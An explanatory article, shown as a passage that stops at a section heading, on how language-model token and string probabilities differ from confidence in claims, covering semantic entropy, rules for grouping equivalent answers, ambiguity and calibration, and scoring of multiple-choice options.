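# Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about claims in language models

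## What a model's probabilities are about

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Today's chatbots and AI agents run on large language models, which companies train on trillions of words and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. The models use these next-text probabilities to produce every answer, so the probabilities can be mistaken for the model's confidence that the answer is true. For example, a doctor who wants to know how likely a reply about a drug interaction is to be true might rely on the probability the model assigned to the reply's wording.

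That number, however, applies to one exact sequence of words. The doctor's question is about a claim, which people can word in many ways without changing whether it is true. Researchers in uncertainty quantification, the field that tries to attach trustworthy confidence figures to a model's output, have had to work out how to get from the probability of a word sequence to confidence in a claim, which takes more than one step.

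### From tokens to strings

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, but words in other languages are split into more tokens. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

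Jurafsky and Martin show the step with a vocabulary cut down to four words. After the opening "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next position. In the textbook's example, "the" gets 0.77 after "all" is added.

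The probability of a longer string follows by multiplication:

P(string | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This is a *string probability*, the probability a model gives to one exact sequence of tokens after a given prompt.

Several things affect a string's probability but have no bearing on whether the string is true. One is length. No factor in the product exceeds 1, so adding a token cannot raise the probability, and Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar note in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) that the expected probability shrinks exponentially as strings get longer. A long true sentence can easily have a much lower probability than a short false one. Another is temperature, a number by which the software divides the logits before it applies softmax.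 At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the textbook's example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, although the model and its logits are unchanged.

A string's probability also depends on the text before it, including text the model has just written. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical question answering, points out that the tokens of an answer can be highly likely after a wrong line of reasoning. If a model has written "3 × 4 = 14, so the answer is", the token "14" is almost certain to come next because it agrees with what the model has already written, so its high probability is little evidence that the arithmetic is right.

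### One claim, several wordings

A *claim* is the content of a sentence, something that can be true or false; philosophers call it a proposition. A *wording* is one particular string that expresses the claim. Suppose someone asks a model when a local museum opened, and the model has five possible replies:

| String | String probability | Claim it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| "1978" | 0.30 | B: the museum opened in 1978 |
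| "1987" | 0.25 | A: the museum opened in 1987 |
| "In 1987" | 0.20 | A |
| "It opened in 1987" | 0.15 | A |
| "1986" | 0.10 | C: the museum opened in 1986 |

The likeliest string is "1978", at 0.30, and it expresses claim B. But the three wordings of claim A add up to 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60, twice as much. A program that returns the single likeliest string will answer 1978 every time, while a program that draws strings at random will answer 1987 six times in ten. (A real model would spread claim B over several wordings as well. Here it has one, to keep the sums short.)

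The figure of 0.60 is a *pooled probability*: the sum of the string probabilities of all wordings of one claim, or the chance that the model will produce the claim in some form. Kuhn and colleagues write it as

P(claim | prompt) = Σ P(string | prompt), summed over every string that expresses the claim.

Pooling also changes how uncertain the model looks overall. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, the sum of −p log p over all possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.54 over the five strings and 0.90 over the three claims. The difference of 0.64 is uncertainty about how to phrase claim A, which doesn't matter to someone asking about the museum. Kuhn and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "It's Paris"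 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Its entropy over strings is 0.94, the same as if the second reply had been "Rome". When the two Paris answers are counted as one, the entropy falls to 0.33. They named the entropy of answers grouped by meaning *semantic entropy*.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) first stated the problem clearly in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, a paper better known for training GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, to write a confidence level next to its answers. Earlier work on confidence had relied on log-probabilities, the logarithms of token probabilities. Lin and colleagues objected that these represent "uncertainty over tokens (ways of expressing a claim)" and not uncertainty about the claim. If a claim has many paraphrases, each one may have a low probability, however strong the evidence for the claim. A person who thinks a vaccine will probably be effective,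 by contrast, is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the word "vaccine". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had already observed in *Surface Form Competition* that wordings such as "computer" and "PC" take probability away from each other, and Lin and colleagues added the consequence for confidence.

The difference between a string and a claim can be called the *wording gap*, and pooling addresses it by adding up the probabilities of strings that express the same claim. In the museum example this is simple addition, but in less simple cases someone has to judge which strings to include. Lin and colleagues thought the sum feasible in some cases, but warned that a complex claim has a vast set of paraphrases with no clear boundary. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) ask whether, if a model predicting a coin toss can output "probably heads", all of that string's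 probability should count towards heads or only part of it. A string may also express several claims at once, in which case it has no single place in the table.

### What pooling leaves open

Suppose the sum is exactly right, and the model will answer 1987 with probability 0.60. The person asking still wants a *credence*, a degree of confidence from 0 to 1 that the museum opened in 1987, and a correct sum does not make 0.60 a good value for it. The difference between how often a model would produce a claim and how likely the claim is to be true is a second gap, the *truth gap*, and grouping wordings better does not narrow it.

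A model's output probabilities differ from credences partly because the probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to 1, while many claims can be true at once. Asked for a fact about Paris, a model may reply that it is the capital of France or that it lies on the Seine. A well-informed person gives both claims a credence close to 1. But if we add up the model's probabilities for every wording of each claim, the two totals cannot both exceed one half, since the model will open with only one of the claims.

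In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) break the probability of a string down into the chance that someone expresses a given message and the chance that the message comes out as that string, with or without a grammatical slip. Their formula has no term for whether the message is true. On this account, a good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", regardless of who actually went, because writers mention some man or other far more often than a person called Cordelia.

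Whether a number can nevertheless serve as a credence is something one can check against outcomes, and the standard check is *calibration*: agreement between confidence and frequency. Of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Lin and colleagues state the condition formally, for every value of p between 0 and 1:

P(the answer is correct | the confidence assigned to it is p) = p

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Suppose a model's leading claim has a pooled probability of about 0.60, as claim A does, on each of 200 questions. The pooled probability is calibrated in that range if 120 of the leading claims are true, and overconfident by 15 percentage points if only 90 are. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so no single answer can confirm or refute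 it. A system that is right on 70% of questions and attaches "70%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) illustrates both gaps with an invented clinical case. A model reads a patient's record and assigns probabilities to two phrases for the same state, 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". When someone rewords the prompt without changing the information in it, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the pooled probability of urgency is still 0.60. Yet the probability that the patient's condition is urgent, given the record, might be 0.51. Getting from 0.60 to 0.51 requires a correction fitted on other cases with reference answers, and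 Dixon insists on testing the correction on cases not used in the fitting. The example keeps the pooled probability fixed for simplicity, but real pooled probabilities may also shift when the prompt changes.

### Three distributions for one coin

Wagner and Abend argue that the truth gap is not only a defect of imperfect models, due to shrink as they improve. Their example is a coin biased towards heads. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 and the model has just two possible outputs, "heads" and "tails", so that wording plays no part. The probability that an ideal model should give to "heads" depends on the task.

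When continuing a text about a coin toss, the ideal model reproduces what writers tend to say. If eight in ten such texts report heads, it gives "heads" a probability of 0.8, regardless of how this coin lands. Text matches events only when it faithfully reports what people observed, and much text does not. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people who write about yellow bananas seldom mention the colour. Beliefs enter text in the same way as observations. If a tenth of the population believes that the Earth is flat, a model that mirrors the population will output that claim a tenth of the time, but 0.1 should not be read as the model's credence in it.

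If the task is to guess the next toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the ideal model gives "heads" a probability of 1. Always guessing heads is right 70% of the time, while guessing heads on 70% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A model trained to answer correctly as often as possible should therefore give its best guess a probability of 1, even when that guess is only slightly more likely than the alternative.

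The right distribution is 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails only when the task is to give the probability of the event itself. Most people who ask about confidence want this distribution, but continuing text or guessing well will not generally produce it.

Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, which pulls its probabilities towards those of writers, and then reward good answers, which pulls them towards the best guess. Researchers have repeatedly found that models trained to follow instructions give their answers higher probabilities than their accuracy warrants, and have usually described this as a calibration failure. Wagner and Abend say that calling this a calibration failure is a category error, because the probability of producing an answer was never supposed to equal the probability that the answer is right. They recommend having the model state the event probability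 in its reply.

The probability a model gives to a token can differ widely from the odds it states for the event. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to flip a coin and respond only with the result. Both models answered "heads" in every run, with a token probability that rounded to 1.0. When the prompt specified a fair coin, the probability was still 0.999 for GPT-4.1 and 0.998 for DeepSeek's model. A die came up 4 every time, and GPT-4.1 gave that token 0.92 even for a fair die, where the true chance is one in six. Competing wordings cannot explain these results, because the replies were single words. Both models could state the correct odds in conversation, but anyone who read the 0.999 as an estimate of the chance of heads would get a figure about 0.5 too high.

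Coins and dice are an extreme case, because there is no fact for the model to know and any valid reply is as good as another. On questions of fact, a model that puts most of its probability on its best guess may still put less there when it has less information, in which case its pooled probabilities are informative about accuracy. Wagner and Abend's argument is a reason not to presume that the two figures should agree. Finding out how closely they do agree for a given model and kind of question requires a comparison with correct answers.

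## Deciding which wordings make the same claim

Pooling requires deciding which strings make the same claim. In the museum example, readers can easily see that "1987", "In 1987" and "It opened in 1987" give the same answer. A program that pools thousands of answers needs a written rule, and its results depend on that rule even when the model's string probabilities stay the same. If the rule treats every distinct string as a distinct claim, the three wordings of claim A are counted separately and "1978" has the highest probability. If the rule is loose enough to group 1986 with 1987, the group gets 0.70, although claim A alone should have 0.60.

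People usually sample answers to find disagreement among them, and a rule that merges different claims hides it. Splitting one claim into several makes the model look less certain than it is.

### Five rules

The rule that needs the least computation cleans up both strings and checks whether they are identical. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) studies when software can act on a model's answer without human review. It lower-cases short answers, removes punctuation and articles, and compares what is left. For numbers, it strips units and thousands separators and tolerates a relative difference of one in a million. Anyone can rerun such a rule on stored answers and get the same groups, which helps if somebody later disputes a decision. But the rule misses paraphrases, so "Yale" and "Yale University" count as different answers.

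Even a simple matching rule can fail to sort answers into consistent groups. Chejarla's rule for dates lets a missing month or day match anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other. A rule for grouping answers has to be transitive, meaning that if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z. Otherwise the groups depend on the order in which the answers arrive. Suppose a program compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group. If "2000" comes first, all three dates go into one group. If 1 January comes first, "2000" joins it and 2 February starts a second group.

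Another rule compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder model produces from text. Each list can be treated as a direction in space, and answers with similar content get similar directions. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated texts. The program groups answers whose similarity exceeds a threshold. This method needs only one run of the encoder per answer, but general-purpose encoders respond mostly to topic and vocabulary. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, paired each of 1,000 correct answers with a copy that changed only the key fact, as in "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid". The average similarity was 0.91, although the two answers in each pair contradict each other.

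Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy, grouped answers by *entailment*. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Classifiers for this task learn from pairs of sentences that people have labelled "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". The grouping then runs as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
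3. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing group, running the classifier twice, once in each direction.
4. If both runs return "entailment", add the answer to that group. If no group passes, start a new one.
5. When every answer has a group, add up the string probabilities in each group or, if the provider doesn't reveal them, count the answers. These totals are the input for semantic entropy.

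Entailment must hold in both directions because one-way entailment only shows that one answer is more specific than the other. "It opened in 1987" entails "It opened in the twentieth century", so a one-way rule could group a precise answer with a nearly useless one. However, the two-way rule also separates "It opened in May 1987" from "It opened in 1987", which most people who asked for the year would treat as the same answer.

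Two-way entailment is transitive in logic, but a classifier's judgments may not be, because it makes mistakes. The order of the answers can therefore affect how they are grouped here too. The procedure is also slow when the answers differ in meaning. If 20 answers all mean different things, the program compares 190 pairs and runs the classifier 380 times.

A large language model can take the classifier's place. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that shows the model the question and two possible answers and asks whether the first semantically entails the second. The steps stay the same, but the LLM was trained on far more text than a small classifier and may recognise that a nickname and an official name belong to one city. Each comparison takes more computation, and the rule for matching answers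 can change without anyone intending it. The prompt came from earlier work with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and when OpenAI retired that model, McCabe and colleagues had to switch to GPT-4o-mini.

The newest of the five rules comes from Hoche and colleagues, who argue that none of the borrowed tools measures the right thing. Someone who pools answers wants to know whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question, a relation they call factual equivalence. To teach an encoder this relation, they sampled many answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and had a second model mark each answer as correct or incorrect. Two correct answers to one question then served as an example of sameness, and a correct and an incorrect answer as an example of difference. The encoder reads the question together with one answer. Training penalises it unless the similarity between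 the two correct answers exceeds the similarity between the correct and the incorrect one by at least 0.2:

loss = max(0, similarity(correct, incorrect) − similarity(correct, other correct) + 0.2)

This removes the need for people to label pairs of answers, but it assumes that all correct answers to a question make the same claim. If the question is "Name a continent", "Asia" and "Africa" are both correct, and training on them would teach the encoder to ignore the difference. The training examples also never pair two wrong answers, so the encoder has to generalise from correct answers to wrong ones. Hoche and colleagues report that it does group identical wrong answers together.

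They tested how well the encoder helped detect errors, using AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Replacing the entailment classifier with the new encoder raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of model and dataset. Across all the scores they tried, AUROC improved in 120 of 126 comparisons. Comparing the answers to one question took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds instead of more than one second. An encoder given the answers without the question did slightly worse in all 18 combinations.

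These gains are large, but AUROC tests the groups only indirectly. Because the encoder was trained on correctness labels, part of its advantage might come from something other than better recognition of wordings that make the same claim, although none of the test datasets appeared in its training. Comparing its groups with groups made by people would test them more directly.

### How often grouping goes wrong

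McCabe and colleagues compared entailment and general-purpose embeddings with a person's judgment of which answers mean the same thing. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo generated short-answer questions, and a person removed duplicates and questions with only one correct answer, which left 131. The researchers collected 100 answers to each question from GPT-4o-mini and had one person sort them by meaning. They then counted how often each method agreed with that person on whether a pair of answers belonged together.

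| Grouping method | Agreement when the person found several groups | Agreement when the person found one group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, small classifier | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Embeddings, five clustering settings | 0.66–0.82 | 0.60–0.80 |

Entailment scored highest on this measure, and the small classifier did about as well as the language model when there were several groups. The lead was narrow. With a well-chosen setting, embeddings came within 0.03 when there were several groups, and they were slightly ahead on another measure of overlap between groupings. Ten answers to a question form 45 pairs, so a program scoring 0.85 would still misjudge about seven of them. Only one person did the sorting, so there is no way to tell how often two people would have agreed.

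The agreement figures seem to conflict with another result from Hoche and colleagues. They gave entailment classifiers pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", and got an average similarity of only 0.29. When they paired a full sentence with the bare answer "Paris", the average was 0.27. The most likely explanation is that McCabe and colleagues sorted answers that one model gave to one prompt, which tend to be similar in form, while Hoche and colleagues chose pairs that differed in form. An entailment classifier may therefore work well on answers in a uniform style but treat one claim as several when some answers are fragments and others are full sentences.

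For very short answers, entailment can do worse than matching cleaned-up text. In November 2026, Chejarla reported the effect of replacing exact matching with entailment in a test of eight models on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets. AUROC fell by 0.011 to 0.026 for every method that relied on agreement between answers. For example, it fell from 0.824 to 0.808 for semantic entropy with five samples.

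Chejarla then inspected 200 of the 9,812 pairs that the classifier had merged. Of these, 175 were acceptable, 9 were debatable and 16, or 8%, were clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 were pairs of short names, such as "Bagpuss" and "Casper" or "kiwano" and "kiwi". Such a merge makes two samples that disagree appear to agree, which hides uncertainty that sampling should reveal.

This result may not apply to entailment in general. Chejarla used a smaller classifier than Kuhn and colleagues because the larger one was too slow for nearly 300,000 pairs, and expects that a larger one would avoid most of the bad merges. A single rater did the audit, which covered only merged pairs and so could not reveal claims that the classifier had wrongly kept apart. Chejarla also did not test whether the wrong merges caused the fall in AUROC. Still, the result makes sense for this kind of question. When the prompt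 asks for a name on a line of its own, wording varies mostly in capitals, punctuation and articles, which exact matching already handles. That leaves few true paraphrases for a classifier to find, but many unrelated names that it could wrongly merge.

No audit can remove the need to choose how fine the groups should be. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) graded the same answers with two automatic checkers. One accepted "2001" where the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year", and the other marked it down as too imprecise. A historian could reasonably accept "2001", while an accountant could reasonably require the fiscal year. Anyone who publishes a pooled probability should therefore report the rule used to group answers and an inspection of some merged and some separated pairs.

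### When two wordings deserve different confidence

A well-known example from philosophy challenges the assumption that two wordings of the same claim should get the same credence, or degree of confidence. "Hesperus" was an ancient name for the bright star seen in the evening and "Phosphorus" for the one seen in the morning, and both turned out to be the planet Venus. David Chalmers, in *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence* (2011), asks how a rational person can be more confident of "Hesperus is F" than of "Phosphorus is F", where F is some property. If a claim consists only of an object and a property, the two sentences make the same claim, and the person has two different credences in it. Yet an early astronomer who had studied only the evening star could rationally have been more confident of the first sentence than of the second.

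Chalmers concludes that credences attach to sets of scenarios rather than to claims of that coarse kind. Scenarios are roughly the ways the world might be that reasoning alone cannot rule out. In some scenarios the evening star and the morning star are different bodies, so the two sentences are true in different sets of scenarios and may have different credences. Other philosophers say that a person does have a credence in the coarse claim, but only under a particular way of thinking about it. On either account, someone recording credences has to note more than which object the claim is about.

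Probability theory limits how far apart the two credences can be. Whenever Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same body, the two sentences are true or false together. Only the remaining possibilities can separate them, which gives

|P(Hesperus is F) − P(Phosphorus is F)| ≤ 1 − P(Hesperus is Phosphorus)

The same limit applies to "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", two names for one drug. Suppose a system gives a credence of 0.9 to "paracetamol is safe with this medicine" and 0.6 to the same sentence about acetaminophen. The gap of 0.3 is coherent only if the system gives at least 0.3 to their being different drugs. If it gives 0.99 to their being the same drug, any gap above 0.01 is an error. If two wordings differ only in grammar, as "It opened in 1987" and "The opening was in 1987" do, there is no fact to be unsure about, so any gap is an error.

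Because reasoning takes effort, a person may also have more confidence in one wording than in an equivalent one. Someone who has not yet multiplied 7 by 13 may be more confident that a hall has 91 seats than that it has 7 × 13 seats. A perfect reasoner would never be in that position. For a limited reasoner, the difference is excusable until they do the multiplication, after which they should be equally confident in both wordings.

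Psychologists have measured how strongly people's judgments depend on wording. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, and the judged probability that A holds rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Support for a description tends to grow when someone *unpacks* it by listing its parts. In one study, people put the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When the categories were heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average estimates were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

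The two totals cannot both be right, because the three categories together make up natural causes. Some of the increase may still be reasonable, because a list can remind people of causes they had overlooked and so give them more information to use. But this doesn't justify giving two different figures once a person has seen both descriptions. Anyone eliciting a confidence from a person or a model can check it by asking about the whole and about its parts, then comparing the totals.

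Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) adopt the strict standard for language models in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They define credence over groups of answers with the same meaning, so two wordings of one answer have the same credence by definition, and a score that differs between them does not represent any such credence. They apply the same standard to questions. For each of 1,500 facts, they asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, one question in two phrasings. They drew 16 answers to each phrasing and calculated the share that gave the most common answer. The two shares differed by 0.163 on average.

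That figure reflects chance differences between draws as well as sensitivity to wording, as Matta and colleagues note. If a model gives an answer half the time, that answer's share will differ by about 0.14 on average between two sets of 16 draws, even when the phrasing is identical. A fair test would first measure the difference between two sets drawn with the same phrasing, then see how much rewording adds to it.

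Their standard suits rewordings that any speaker of the language would recognise as equivalent. When the equivalence depends on a fact, such as two names referring to the same drug, a gap between scores may mean only that the model hasn't learned that fact. Asking the model about the fact directly will show whether it has. How to group such answers depends on what the number is for. A patient asking whether a tablet is safe needs the two names treated as one, but a researcher studying what the model has learned should keep them separate.

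### One wording, several claims

A single string may also make different claims, depending on what the question meant. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. If a model answers "Scarlett Johansson" every time, every grouping rule will put its answers in one group with a pooled probability of 1, which doesn't reflect the chance that the person meant the 1967 film. Meanings may also change during an exchange, as when two debaters use one phrase in different senses.

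Agreement between a model's answers is a less reliable sign of confidence when the question is ambiguous. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), Tomov and colleagues compared models' answers with a correct distribution over answers instead of a single correct answer. Suppose half of the people who ask about the snake mean one film and half mean the other. A model that gives each actor a probability of 0.5 matches the correct distribution, but its answers disagree as much as those of a model guessing between two names. A model that knows only the newer film gives one name every time and looks certain. According to the summary by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Tomov and colleagues proved that scores based on agreement between answers, or between several models, are guaranteed to correlate with a model's lack of knowledge only when the question is unambiguous. On ambiguous questions, they found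 that such scores were close to random.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment to separate two ways this happens. They built 539 sets of three related questions and had people check them. The first question in each set has one correct answer. The second accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a detail needed to answer it, as in "When was that building constructed?" They put the questions to five models released in 2024 and 2025 and computed 16 uncertainty scores.

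The uncertainty scores were too high when several answers were correct. If a model spreads its probability evenly over N correct answers, the score rises with N even though the model has made no mistake. The scores were too low when the question lacked a detail. The models chose an interpretation and answered, and their scores were lower than on questions they got wrong. They asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of these questions, and three of the five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, never did.

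Both problems made the scores worse at picking out bad answers. Goloburda and colleagues measured this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if it removes the bad answers first. For semantic entropy, the ratio was 0.589 on questions with one answer, 0.429 on questions with several, and 0.444 on a mix of one-answer and underspecified questions.

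The low rate of clarification is weaker evidence about the models than it might seem. The prompt asked for only the answer, in one sentence, which discourages clarifying questions, and the experiment left out models that reason before they answer. The prompt is less of a problem for the finding about the scores, because many programs that sample answers use prompts like it. Such programs will tend to record high confidence for an underspecified question without indicating that anything was missing.

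Staliūnaitė and colleagues found the same weakness in questions that people had actually asked, such as "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", where both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are plausible answers. Error rates rose steeply with uncertainty on clear questions but were similar at low and high uncertainty on ambiguous ones. Correcting for estimated ambiguity helped. For one 14-billion-parameter model, it raised the rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on a set of ambiguous questions and from 0.641 to 0.759 on ordinary trivia. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose their settings using the same questions on which they report results.

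The two studies define a correct answer differently, so a confidence score would mean something different in each. Goloburda and colleagues marked every definite answer to an underspecified question as wrong, because the model should have asked for clarification. Staliūnaitė and colleagues accepted an answer if it was right on any plausible reading. For the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", where both 256 and 21 are defensible, their corrected method lowered the estimated chance of error from 73.8% to 0.0%. That may be reasonable as an estimate of whether the answer is right on some reading, but someone who wanted the other number would still have received the wrong one.

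In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) try to measure ambiguity directly, without collecting answers. They ask a model to write out different readings of a question, group the readings by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups. They argue that answers can hide ambiguity, because a model that knows little may give the same guess for every reading. Their method needed much less computation than methods that compare answers and detected ambiguous inputs slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.633 against 0.609. Both scores are closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect detection (1).

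Proposals for grouping readings conflict over which readings count as the same. Tang and colleagues treat two readings as equivalent if they lead to the same answer. Nahum and colleagues keep such readings separate, and give the example of the tallest building in the world, which may be the same building whether one measures to the highest occupied floor or to the tip. Merging the readings does no harm if the reader only needs the building's name. To assign a credence, one has to keep them separate, because "tallest by occupied floor" and "tallest to the tip" are different claims, and a new tower with a long spire could make the second false and leave the first true.

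Once the readings are explicit, the chance that an answer serves the person who asked is a sum over them:

P(answer is right for the asker) = Σ P(reading) × P(answer is right | reading)

Suppose the question doesn't name the film, and six in ten people who ask it mean the 2016 one. A model's credence that Scarlett Johansson voiced the snake in that film is 0.95. Her name is the wrong answer for everyone else, so the chance that it is right for the person asking is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, which is lower than the model's credence in the claim that names the film.

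## Scoring a fixed set of answers

Many tests come with a list of candidate answers, so the software only has to rank them. It gives the model the question, computes the string probability of each candidate as a continuation, and picks the candidate with the highest probability. Each candidate is one known string, so nobody has to collect answers and group them by meaning. But the model spreads its probability over every string it could write, and most of those strings are not on the list.

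### Competition from unlisted wordings

Holtzman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may well give a high probability to baths in general, but most of it will go to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and little to the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath". They call this *surface form competition*. In another of their examples, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A."

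Their correction divides each answer's probability by the probability it had before the model saw the question:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | domain)

The domain is a short stub such as "the answer is:", which sets up the kind of text to come without giving the question. With invented numbers for two of the options:

| Option | Probability after the question | Probability after the stub alone | Ratio |
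|---|---|---|---|
| "puddle" | 0.03 | 0.003 | 10 |
| "whirlpool bath" | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |

"Puddle" has a higher string probability than "whirlpool bath", but adding the question makes "whirlpool bath" 100 times more likely and "puddle" only 10 times more likely, so the corrected score is higher for "whirlpool bath".

Bayes' rule shows why this should help. Within the domain,

P(answer | question) / P(answer) = P(question | answer) / P(question)

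P(question) is the same for every option, so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by P(question | answer). Every option is then scored by how well it predicts the same string, the question, so an answer no longer loses probability to its paraphrases. Holtzman and colleagues checked this with the sentence "The bar closed because it was 3 AM". Changing the time to 3:30 lowered the log-probability of the ending from about −16 to −20, making it roughly 55 times less likely. When the model instead had to predict "the bar closed" from the time, both versions scored about −12.

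On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%. With that model, it was the best method or tied for best on 10 of 16 test sets. It lowered accuracy on others, for example from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier half of a school science test. This is probably because many correct answers in that test are stock phrases, so an answer's high probability without the question is a clue that it is correct.

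It is less certain that competition explains the gains. Holtzman and colleagues reversed a whole test set of causes and effects, which removes competition. If competition were the whole problem, plain string probability should have done about as well on the reversed set as the correction did on the original. For the four GPT-3 models, reversal changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.0 points, while the correction had raised it by between 1.2 and 6.0 points on the original set. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because the reversed sentences read less naturally. Another possibility is that the ratio also corrects for the higher probability of common phrases, which they would have even if no answer had a synonym.

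The ratios can exceed 1, so they are not credences either. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.91 for the bath and 0.09 for the puddle. By Bayes' rule, these are the right probabilities if exactly one of the two options is correct and both were equally likely beforehand, but those assumptions come from the user, not the model.

### When competition can change the choice

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can matter at all. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything unlisted. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to paraphrases of "puddle", the puddle would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In general, competition cannot change the choice if

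1 − (sum of the listed options' probabilities) < P(top option) − P(second option)

The museum example fails this test. If the listed options are "1978" at 0.30 and "1987" at 0.25, the gap between them is 0.05 and the unlisted strings have a total probability of 0.45. Pooling reverses the order of the two options in this example.

The same quantities also limit the pooled probability. In the bath example it must lie between 0.55 and 0.65, because the unlisted strings can add at most 0.10. Anyone who reports an option's probability can also report this range without extra work.

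The simplest way to reduce the unlisted share is to show the model the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with six models and three test sets. With lettered options and one worked example in the prompt, every model assigned nearly all its probability to the listed options. Higher probability on the options did not always come with higher accuracy. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the rank correlation between the two was −0.84 for two models trained only to predict text, and close to +1 for two models trained to follow instructions.

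An experiment that showed models the answer options without the question helps explain this. Seeing the options alone raised the combined probability that models gave them on MMLU from about 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that probability by only 3 more points, but raised accuracy by 12 points. A model can learn from the list which strings are allowed as answers without getting any better at choosing among them.

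Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that the ratio correction always helped when the prompt left out the options, but generally hurt the strongest models, which did best when the prompt included the options. They point out that the correction introduces another form of competition, because an answer that fits many questions has to share its probability among them and so gets a low score.

Developers still need these scores for models in early training, which cannot yet use lettered options. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared evaluation set-ups that differed in a single choice. The ratio separated models from chance more clearly than the alternative in 66% of comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters, but in 17% for three models with 7 to 9 billion. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the direction agrees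 with the 2023 result.

### Long answers and short ones

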